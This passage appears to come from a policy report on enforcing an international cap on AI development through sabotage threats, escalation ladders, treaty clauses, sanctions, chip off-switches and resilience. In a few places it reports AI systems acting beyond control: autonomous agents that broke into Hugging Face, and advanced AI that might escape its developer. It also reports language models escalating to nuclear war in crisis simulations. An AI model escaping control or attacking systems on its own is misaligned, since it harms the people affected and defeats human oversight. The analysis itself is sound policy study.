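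In the earlier example, a response with a 60% chance of success was worthwhile up to a war risk of 5.5%. If the responder also expects to lose 20 units to counter-retaliation, the limit falls to 3.5%. Covert sabotage with a 20% chance of success prevents only 20 units of harm on average, less than the 25 the responder now expects to lose, so it is not worthwhile even with no risk of war. The prospect of sabotage in return can thus deter the milder responses even without a nuclear threat.

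A country with little advanced AI has less to fear from this. Delaney suggests in his IAPS review that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI, since it can't otherwise compete.

Wildeford and Delaney also describe how the United States could reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardening those projects and concealing how advanced they are. They call this policy risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed red lines. Under a cap, the same policy would look like preparation for a breach. A government that intended to comply might still want some of these measures, because a rival with bad intelligence could attack it by mistake.

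### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make mutual assured destruction work and find each one missing or doubtful in MAIM. The table paraphrases their comparison.

| Nuclear deterrence | AI standoff |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger. | AI advances gradually, so no single step clearly calls for a response. |
| The victim can see missiles coming. | A developer may hide a project, and rivals may misjudge how dangerous it is. |
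| The victim knows who attacked. | Attackers could use AI to imitate another country's methods. |
| Enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate. | Nobody knows whether a country could still hit back after an attack by advanced AI. |
| Retaliation almost certainly devastates the attacker. | Sabotage may fail, and the developer can rebuild or move. |
| It is very hard to lose control of the weapons. | An advanced AI might escape its developer's control. |
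| Both sides understand the situation. | Governments do not yet widely understand or accept MAIM. |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. They compared it with mutual assured destruction to help readers understand it, but their argument rests on features of AI itself. Because MAIM works by prevention rather than retaliation, they liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They add that nuclear deterrence has survived even though reality has strained its assumptions. MAIM also has a more modest aim, which is to hold for some years until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

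Hendrycks and Khoja successfully answer the objection about surviving forces, because a state that acts before its rival finishes an AI system doesn't need weapons that could survive an attack by that system. Mutual understanding may also improve with time. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are only partly right about attribution, since anonymous sabotage may give a developer little reason to comply.

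Despite their reply, sabotage has to work reliably, and if anything, prevention requires more reliability than retaliation does. On average, a 10% chance of a nuclear war that causes a loss of 1,000 units is as bad as a certain loss of 100, but a 10% chance that sabotage ruins a project reduces a gain of 100 by only 10.

Hendrycks and Khoja also leave the objection about counter-retaliation unanswered. They say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, but they mean retaliation by the state that carries out the sabotage, while the objection concerns what the victim does afterward. Iran, which they use as a comparison, did respond to the American strikes of June 2025. It gave warning and then fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped soon afterward. Washington could take that risk partly because Iran had no nuclear weapons, and it would have to be much more careful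 with China, which has them.

Hendrycks and Khoja also defend MAIM more broadly by arguing that the race is dangerous with or without it. They see the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor, and a rival that sabotages its project as defending itself. Even without MAIM, they argue, Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their view, clear escalation ladders, regular talks and inspections would at least make a conflict that was coming anyway more orderly.

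A model from RAND supports the premise. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the American and Chinese pursuit of AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but if the two countries interact only once, they sabotage each other. The competition gets worse when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated interaction or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and AI that does not do what its developers intend. These results depend on the model's assumed payoffs, which real governments may not share.

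But even if governments are strongly tempted to sabotage each other, fear of the consequences may stop them. The comparison with an uncontrolled race also fits MAIM better than it fits a cap. Once both sides are complying with a cap, there is no race for the threats to restrain, so a cap backed by dangerous threats should be compared with the same cap backed by milder ones.

### Threats that leave something to chance

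In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how a state can use the danger of war even if it would never choose to start one. It makes a "threat that leaves something to chance" by taking a step that might lead to war through accident, panic or a subordinate's decision. Its rival can believe this threat because carrying it out only requires the state to accept a small risk, which the rival shares, rather than do something suicidal.

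The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 shows how such risks arise. President Kennedy blockaded Cuba rather than attack the Soviet missiles there. On October 27, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to later Soviet accounts, the exhausted captain considered using the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped dissuade him. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. Neither leader had ordered these escalations, and both had reason to fear more. The next day, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

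After a breach of an AI cap, the responder might start with covert sabotage, continue with open cyberattacks and then put its forces on alert. Suppose, as before, that the breach does the responder 100 units of harm, each step does it 5 and a war would do it 1,000. The responder would never start a war to stop the breach. But a step with a 2% risk of war does it 25 units of harm on average (5 plus 2% of 1,000), so the step is worth taking if the breacher has more than a 25% chance of giving in.

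If the breacher holds out, the responder faces the same choice again, and the same reasoning may recommend another step. The risks build up as follows, if each step is independent of the others:

| Risk of war at each step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

Ten steps that each carry a 2% risk of war together carry an 18% risk, and the expected harm from that risk is greater than the harm from the breach. A government that would have rejected an 18% risk at the outset could still accept it 2% at a time. The responder should notice that a breacher that has held out through nine steps is less likely to give in at the tenth. By then, however, the responder's leaders may have staked so much on winning that they find it hard to stop.

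The breacher faces a similar decision. If it would also lose 1,000 units in a war, holding out through another step with a 2% risk of war means an average loss of 20. With 100 to gain, it should hold out only if it sees more than a 20% chance that the responder is about to stop. Robert Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990) models contests like this one, in which each side must guess how much risk the other will accept. The more determined side doesn't always win, because the other may bluff successfully.

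An AI project also gives the breacher an advantage that the Soviet Union lacked in Cuba, because the breacher may only need the responder to be slow, not to give up. If the project will pay off in six months and the responder takes one step a month, each with a 2% risk of war, the breacher can reach its goal at a total risk of 11%. To prevent this, the responder would have to move faster or take bigger risks, and either would leave less time to correct a mistake.

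A state could also make its threat more believable by giving machines part of the decision. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), recent experiments suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may gain credibility because people have less control over them. But Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Both governments seem to prefer a less automatic threat to a greater chance of accidental war.

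### Fighting before the balance shifts

A government might also choose war deliberately, rather than only risk it, because it expects to be in a much worse position later. James Fearon explained the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there is usually some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to honor the settlement once it is strong enough to demand more.

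Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units, and a war would cost each of them 20. Each has a 50% chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to either. They can avoid war by splitting the 100 evenly. But suppose one of them is about to complete an AI system that will raise its chance of winning to 90%. Fighting would then be worth 70 to the stronger state, so it would never leave its rival more than 30. The rival couldn't gain anything by fighting, so it might have to accept nothing. If they settled halfway between 0 and 30, the rival would get 15, which is less than the 30 it can expect from fighting now.

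Both states would gain if the stronger one could permanently guarantee its rival 40. The stronger state would keep 60, twice what it could expect from a war today. But nothing would stop it from breaking the guarantee later.

Small shifts in power do not create this problem. If the AI system raised its owner's chance of winning to only 60%, an even split of the gains from peace would leave the rival with 40 units, so it would prefer to wait. The rival would want to fight only if that chance rose above 70%, a shift of more than 20 points, because a war costs 20 units. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that scholars had usually explained separately.

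An American project close to superintelligence might look to Beijing like such a shift. In his IAPS review, Delaney considers how Washington could make a promise of restraint believable. It could build into its AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and have them block any attempt to create a new AI without the rule. He thinks the United States may be reluctant to limit itself that much. He also notes that even a state with a decisive advantage might leave a rival alone, because it would still lose money and trade by subduing the rival, and possibly cities if some of the rival's nuclear weapons survived. This might reassure Beijing a little, but it wouldn't commit Washington to restraint.

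Mazarr writes that great powers facing threats of this kind "have sometimes lashed out in preventive wars." In a passage quoted by Import AI, the RAND paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that such attacks are most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

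All of these are beliefs that could be wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power. He argues that nobody could test such an attack in the real world, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and prepare other ways to deliver a bomb. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that stability depends on what leaders think is possible. A state might attack because it feared a disarming strike that its rival could not carry out.

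Nuclear weapons also make war less worthwhile. If each side would lose 200 units in a war instead of 20, fighting now is worth −150, and the weaker state would do better to give up everything in dispute. A preventive war against a nuclear power makes sense only to leaders who think that losing the AI race would be about as bad as a nuclear war. In 1964, American officials did not think that China getting its first bomb would be that close to a nuclear war in severity.

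According to preventive war theory, a cap removes the motive for such a war by preventing a shift in power, as long as both sides comply. But once one side discovers that the other has breached the cap, its threat to attack becomes more believable, because waiting would leave it weaker. The breacher can reduce the danger of attack by stopping and admitting inspectors, though promising to use its new system responsibly would help much less.

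### Exercises and simulated crises

No state has yet attacked a nuclear power's AI project, so the evidence comes from games. David Abecassis of MIRI describes tabletop exercises in which the sides sabotaged each other, a dynamic he calls stable. This fits the idea that states would mostly answer retaliation with more sabotage, although players in a game don't face the risk of a real war.

Another game, Intelligence Rising, has had more violent results. Its teams represent governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. The game's developers found that governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). They said this concern had been growing over time. The players were imagining future technology under rules the developers had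 written, so the game cannot show how often real governments would do the same.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario in RAND exercises where participants advise an American president. The participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have built AGI and asked for government support.

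Participants who thought that whoever built AGI first would gain an advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Before choosing, participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the advantage from building AGI first would last. The exercise suggests how advisers might argue, but it did not test how China would react to their recommendations.

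Simulations with language models produce far more data. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 crises. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. On some turns, the program randomly replaced a player's choice with a more severe one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

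Threats seldom worked in these games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

Believing each other's threats did not reliably keep the players from escalating, either. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished the game by turn 7. Payne calls this a "credibility trap," in which each side believes the other's threats and escalates instead of backing down. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, such as alerts. What each side expects the other to do seems to matter more than how sure it is. However, each model played itself only once, so these games show at most that mutual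 credibility is compatible with both outcomes.

Deadlines had a clearer effect. Against other models, GPT-5.2 was usually cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four, but it won six of the eight games with one. Its typical peak rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. A responder would face a similar deadline if a breach were about to give the violator an advantage.

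Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and an accident escalated it to all-out war. Schelling's method exploits this danger of accidental escalation.

The rules of the simulation encouraged some of this aggression. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to support all of his findings with confidence. He also cites earlier work in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. His results are a good reason not to let such models make crisis decisions, but they are weak evidence of what a president would do.

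### Delaney's estimates

Delaney's IAPS review combines the 70% and 60% estimates mentioned earlier with a third, for whether the United States would back down. Each estimate assumes that the steps before it hold:

| Step | Estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely | 70% | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
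| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

He describes the final 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But the second step already includes a six-month delay, so by his figures the chance of a delay is 42%. The 25% is the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then gives way. The other 17% is the chance that the attacks work but the United States refuses to back down, which is probably the most dangerous outcome.

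The figures are one analyst's judgments, and people who replied to the review disagreed in both directions. One put the three steps at 90%, 95% and 70%, or about 60% together, but only for milder attacks such as cyberattacks. Another was much more skeptical that Chinese leaders would be sure enough of the danger to risk war. The method also leaves out deterrence that succeeds without an attack. If Washington expected effective sabotage and held back, China would never need to act, and the second step would look like a failure.

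Delaney suggests that the United States might back down because the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and because the country could achieve most of its aims in a world where both countries survive. But giving in could look weak, and China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on. The United States would be more likely to escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

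Delaney was writing about a race without a cap, and a cap could make the third step more likely. If China had kept to the limit, it could offer to stop the sabotage as soon as the United States returned to compliance. American leaders would find that easier to accept than a demand to fall behind. But the offer would be worth little if China had used the months of delay to start a matching breakout.

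### False alarms and third parties

A war over a cap could also begin with a false alarm. On November 9, 1979, American warning computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

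A missile strike on data centers would put an officer like Petrov in a harder position. Delaney notes in his IAPS review that China's longest-range missiles do not seem to allow a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. An American officer would see a handful of incoming missiles and have to guess what they carried. The small number might reassure the officer, as it did Petrov, but only if the officer knew that China had a reason to launch a few conventional missiles. China could announce its target in advance, but that would give the defenders time to prepare.

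People also trust alarms more during a crisis. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In quiet times, when the daily chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. If a dispute over sabotaged data centers raises the daily chance to one in a thousand, the same alarm has about a 50% chance of being real. A false alarm is then much more likely to start a war, even though the equipment is no worse.

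Sarah Kreps argues in her collection with colleagues that a long period of uncertainty about rivals' AI is more dangerous than AGI itself, because it gives governments more time to misjudge one another. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks the main problem is the speed of the race, which leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. A cap with inspections could address both concerns by slowing development and reducing uncertainty, but without inspections the slower pace would give governments more time to grow suspicious of one another.

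A third country could also start the war. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn discussed "catalytic war," in which a third party draws two great powers into a war with each other. A cap between the United States and China would not bind Russia, which, on Delaney's reasoning, has its own motives to disrupt American AI. If Russia sabotaged an American laboratory during a dispute between the United States and China, it would slow the leading AI power and turn suspicion on Beijing.

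Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make such deception easier, because it could copy another country's coding style and methods. They also worry about attacks by autonomous AI systems with no clear operator, like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Beijing could use the new incident channel to deny responsibility for an attack on an American laboratory, but the denial would be less believable if China had already threatened to sabotage American projects. A state that relies on such threats therefore becomes the obvious suspect for attacks that others carry out.

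## Responses designed to be carried out

After a breach, the responder has to choose a response, justify it and guess how the breacher will react, often within weeks. The two sides could settle some of this when they negotiate the cap. The responder's condition for acting is s·H > C + e·W. A good arrangement would raise s, the chance that a response succeeds, or lower e, the risk that it starts a war. Either change would also raise r, the breacher's estimate of the chance of a response. A rival approach tries to reduce H, the harm that a breach does, so that a response is less necessary.

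### A published ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues want each state to make its escalation ladder clear. Two states under a cap could agree on a single ladder. For example, exceeding a compute ceiling by up to 5% might lead to extra inspections, exceeding it by more might lead to a halt in chip sales, and a secret intelligence recursion might lead to cyberattacks on the project.

Publishing the ladder would mainly lower e. A government whose data center had just failed could see which step its rival had reached and what came next, so it would be less likely to mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Suppose a response would lead to war 6% of the time without a published ladder and 3% of the time with one. In the main example, responding is worthwhile only below 5.5%, so the responder would accept the breach unless the ladder had been published. Publication also makes leaders slightly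 more likely to follow through, because skipping a promised step would make them look weak.

When a ladder sets out the penalty for each breach in advance, a laboratory may decide that the breach is worth the penalty. One that badly wants 5% more computing power, for example, may willingly accept the inspections. The parties could make each step a minimum and punish repeated breaches more severely, but the ladder would then be less predictable.

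### Treaty clauses that authorize action

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go further and write the response into a treaty. The draft, by MIRI's technical governance team, would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the ceiling in this report's examples. Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and handle complaints as follows:

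| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the complaint | Accused state | 36 hours |
| Explain the activity | Accused state | 5 days |
| Approve an inspection of the suspected site | Council, by consensus | None given |
| Open the site | Accused state | 24 hours after the Council calls for it |
| Require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" | Council | None given |

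Protective Actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence may take them without waiting for the Council. Except in emergencies, it must try milder measures first, such as sanctions and visa bans. It must also publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterward.

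The promise not to retaliate and the published limits are meant to lower e, and the explicit authorization is expected to raise r by strengthening deterrence. But the state most likely to retaliate is the one under attack, and it will probably deny having broken the agreement. If it did break the agreement, it has little reason to honor the clause about retaliation. The required statement makes it harder to keep sabotage secret, though secrecy may do more than any promise to prevent retaliation. Like the alliance treaties that Reiter examined, the clause lets members do nothing.

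The rule on inspections is a more serious weakness. If approval requires two members to agree and one of them is the accused, the accused can block the inspection. The drafters modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. An AI cap could copy this rule, with more countries on the council. Even so, no member of the convention requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

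The draft also rules out answering one breakout with another, the response rivals would find easiest to believe. A member must give 12 months' notice before leaving and must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters. If it then works toward superintelligence, it remains subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would threaten everyone, no matter who built it, so they believe a second project would only add to the danger. But they concede that leaders who suspect a secret project may consider nullifying the agreement and racing. A government that fears its rival more than it fears AI is unlikely to give up that option.

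A slower breach would leave more time to respond. The Council could limit annual chip production so that no member builds up spare capacity. The drafters also considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that tracking chips was practical enough to make this unnecessary, and that the world would lose too much by giving up the chips' permitted uses.

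### Sanctions that return without a vote

Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally veto sanctions, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a "snapback" mechanism that got around this veto. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the Council lifted sanctions. If a participant notified the Council of "significant non-performance," the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that continuation and so ensure that the sanctions returned.

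France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback in August 2025. On September 19, the Council voted down a resolution to extend the relief, and the sanctions returned on September 27, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Russia and China opposed the sanctions but could not stop them. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad and halt arms deals with Iran, among other measures, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026).

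Enforcing the sanctions required further decisions, which Russia and China could block. They say the snapback was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good on October 18, 2025, when the underlying resolution was due to expire. A year after the snapback, the committee overseeing the sanctions still had no chair and could not work. Russia and China had also rejected eight candidates for the expert panel meant to monitor compliance. On September 17, 2026, they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 Council members voted for it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). NDTV suggests that Western governments could set up their own monitoring team, as happened after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea.

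The mechanism was also not fully automatic, because a party to the deal had to decide to use it. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, but the three European governments acted only two months before the option expired. Russia and China argue that the three had lost the right to use it by violating the deal themselves, and that the United States had lost it by withdrawing in 2018. A state accused of breaking an AI cap would probably make similar accusations, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on who may trigger a response and whether that party's own compliance matters.

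The snapback of sanctions has not brought Iran back into compliance. In September 2026, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. But the United States and Israel had bombed Iran's nuclear sites before the snapback and went to war with Iran afterward, so it is hard to say what the sanctions would have achieved on their own.

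For an AI cap, snapback would mainly raise r. Washington can already stop its own chip sales, so snapback would help most by committing allies in advance. If the Netherlands and Japan had agreed that equipment sales would end 30 days after a complaint unless a majority voted to continue them, they could not delay the cutoff by debating the evidence. But s would stay low, because the project would keep the chips it already had.

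### Keeping data centers vulnerable

The parties could raise s by agreeing to leave their AI projects open to attack. The closest precedent is the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defense sites each, and later to one. Neither country could hope to shield its people from retaliation, so neither could expect to survive if it struck first. An AI version would forbid burying large data centers, surrounding them with air defenses or splitting a project among many sites. A state that abandoned such an agreement would remain exposed for years, because burying a data center takes that long.

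The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, despite the Krasnoyarsk radar. It ended because the United States wanted protection from threats other than Russia. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never come into force. In 2018, President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defenses.

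An agreement not to harden data centers would run into the same trouble sooner. Iran has already attacked data centers in the Gulf, and few governments would leave a site worth tens of billions of dollars undefended against drones to make it easier for a rival superpower to destroy. The agreement could allow light defenses, but the parties would then argue about what counts as light.

The comparison is also flawed. The ABM Treaty left cities exposed while both sides protected their missiles in hardened silos and submarines. Mazarr argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, and that MAIM instead relies on a constant threat of one. An agreement not to harden data centers would preserve the ability to strike first. This would raise s but might also raise e, since each side would know that the other could wreck its AI industry without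 warning.

Building data centers far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, lowers e because a strike would kill fewer people, though the owner might still treat the strike as an attack on its territory. Scher and colleagues mention the bolder option of moving key AI hardware to third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. A host that denied the owner access would run much less risk of war than a rival that fired missiles. But the owner would have to trust the host not to seize the chips for its own use or give in to pressure from the other side. Few countries could supply several gigawatts of electricity and also resist pressure from both the United States and China.

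### Off-switches and licensed chips

Scher and colleagues also describe two ways to build the response into the hardware. American and Chinese officials could install off-switches in each other's clusters, allowing either government to shut down the other's chips permanently. Or manufacturers could fit new AI chips with locks that disable the chips unless several governments keep approving their licenses. The draft agreement leaves both ideas as options for states worried about withdrawals, but it lists remote deactivation by the Executive Council among the possible verification methods.

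Licenses are harder to evade than a remote shutdown signal. An owner might block the signal by disconnecting its data center, but licensed chips stop when no approval arrives, so disconnecting them would also lead to a shutdown. As with snapback, the response happens by default. A leader who would hesitate to order an attack only has to withhold approval, which should raise r. The response is also bloodless, which should lower e.

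Licenses would also solve the timing problem of a chip cutoff. In the earlier example, a cutoff came nine months too late. If licenses lasted one month, the response would take effect within a month of the decision and four months after the breach began, as quickly as sabotage.

Even a one-month license may be too long for a large project, since a million chips could exceed a cap of 10^26 operations tenfold in that time. The parties could shorten the licenses, or make each one cover a fixed number of operations instead of a fixed period.

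The hardware for these responses is not ready. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that current monitoring technology probably had flaws that chip owners could exploit, and said research on verifying AI agreements was at an early stage. Until the technology matures, they say, inspectors would have to be on site continuously or the chips would have to be off. Locks would also not restrict chips already in use, which can run for years. Chinese factories would have to install locks that the US government trusts.

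A cruder method, available now, is to connect a cluster's chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so such a cluster can serve users but can't easily train a new model. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody replaced the cables. Slow cables would also do less to stop AI systems from doing research, since research involves running models as well as training them.

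### Abuse, theft and first use

A government that can switch off its rival's chips may do so in a dispute unrelated to the cap. Washington and Beijing have both used chips and minerals as leverage in wider trade disputes, and an off-switch would be far more powerful. China is already suspicious, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any and argued that built-in off-switches would help hackers.

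Requiring both governments to approve each shutdown would prevent abuse, but the accused government would never approve the shutdown of its own chips. One compromise is to give each government a key and a neutral body a third, and to require any two keys for a shutdown. The United States could then shut down Chinese chips if the neutral body agreed, and China could do the same to American chips. Each government would still worry about the other's influence over the neutral body.

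Even an honest government might use its switch too readily, because the switch works so well. In the earlier detection example, a single alarm had only a 32% chance of being correct, and responding was worthwhile up to a war risk of about 1.4%. If an off-switch raised s from 0.6 to 0.95, that limit would rise to about 2.5%. A bloodless shutdown might well carry less risk than that, so the responder would press the switch even though the alarm was probably false.

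Another danger is that someone might steal the codes, or find a flaw in the locks, and disable many sites at once, including those that hospitals and banks depend on. The attack on Hugging Face shows that the attacker need not be a person. Adding key holders makes it harder for one attacker to trigger a shutdown, but if chips need every holder's approval to keep running, one holder's failure could stop them all.

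A permanent shutdown would also reward whoever acted first in a crisis. If both armies relied on AI, each might press its switch mainly because it feared the other was about to. Schelling called this kind of pressure the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Governments would presumably refuse to put foreign-controlled switches in their military computers. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, but a government would find it easiest to hide a breach there.

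A safer switch would pause an equal amount of computing power on both sides while inspectors investigated. Neither government would gain by using it first, and a false accusation would hurt the accuser too. Suppose the pause raised the responder's own loss from 5 units to 25. After a single alarm, a shutdown would be worthwhile only if the risk of war were below about 0.5%. After two independent alarms, it would be worthwhile at a risk of up to about 5%, so the switch would still be useful when the evidence was good.

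### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller would rather prepare for a rival's lead than try to prevent it. They think a major danger is the expectation that the first state to achieve AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because it drives an all-out race. Their AGI Rideout strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster however AI develops and keep as many options open as it can, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these evolve.

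The two RAND researchers draw on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, such as the missile submarine, the standard example. Once a country had weapons that would survive a surprise attack, it no longer had to fire early for fear of losing them. A country that could survive its rival's AI breakthrough would likewise have less reason to start a war to prevent it.

Preparing to withstand a breach mainly reduces H, the harm the breach causes. In the main example, responding costs 5 units and works 60% of the time. If preparation reduced the harm from 100 units to 8, a response would prevent an average of 4.8 units of harm, which is less than it costs, so it would not be worthwhile even with no risk of war.

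The strategy also reduces G, the breacher's gain, because a lead is worth less against a country that can withstand it. If G fell from 100 to below 10, the breacher would gain less than the 10 units it gives up to carry out the breach, even if nobody detected it. This may be the best argument for Rideout under a cap. Unlike every threat in the earlier sections, a country's ability to cope with a breach does not depend on detecting the breach or on the breacher expecting a response.

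Mazarr proposes a related plan called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Washington would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. The plan centers on resilience throughout society, including safer infrastructure, much better cybersecurity and practice at operating when systems fail. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of RAND also argues that resilience is part of competing well.

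Mazarr's case rests on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. He expects many advantages to take years to produce results, because people must validate discoveries and manufacture goods. He expects a series of smaller emergencies during that time, such as cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and AI systems that cause harm on their own. Bombing another country's data centers would prevent few of these emergencies.

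He also thinks the threat behind MAIM is not credible. He argues that without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory, and that a state could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence beforehand.

A promise not to attack is also hard to make credible, since a government that feared domination would be tempted to break it. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. He proposes hiding, dispersing and defending the AI industry so that attacks are unlikely to succeed, although this would also make a cap harder to enforce. He considers enforced limits less suitable than resilience and reassurance anyway. A cap could still include his promise if the parties relied on sanctions and on matching any breakout.

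### What defenders of sabotage threats would answer

Hendrycks and colleagues would object that some leads are too large for a rival to withstand. They compare a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If an intelligence recursion fitted a decade of progress into a year, a rival would have to redesign its defenses ten times as fast as it does now, against weapons it had never seen, and preparing for a gradual race would only delay its defeat.

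They would also point out that the breacher might lose control of its own system. Counters to Chinese weapons, or the ability to retaliate against Beijing, would be of little use against an AI that Beijing did not control. More broadly, Scher and colleagues expect AI to help create some weapons that are cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defense eventually wins, as it might in cybersecurity, attackers may have the advantage at first.

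A third reply is that promising not to interfere would remove the pressure to accept inspections. Without inspections, each side would know less about the other's progress and might fear the worst.

These replies are convincing if a breach leads quickly to superintelligence, and much weaker if it produces a lead of several months in ordinary AI. Nobody knows which is more likely, so a government would do well to choose measures that help in both cases. Strengthening power grids, hospitals and the systems that control nuclear weapons reduces both the gain from a breach and the harm it does, without protecting the project that broke the cap. Burying and dispersing data centers does protect that project, so this kind of resilience is incompatible with an enforceable cap. A state that wants both should therefore put most of its effort into protecting everything except its largest AI projects.
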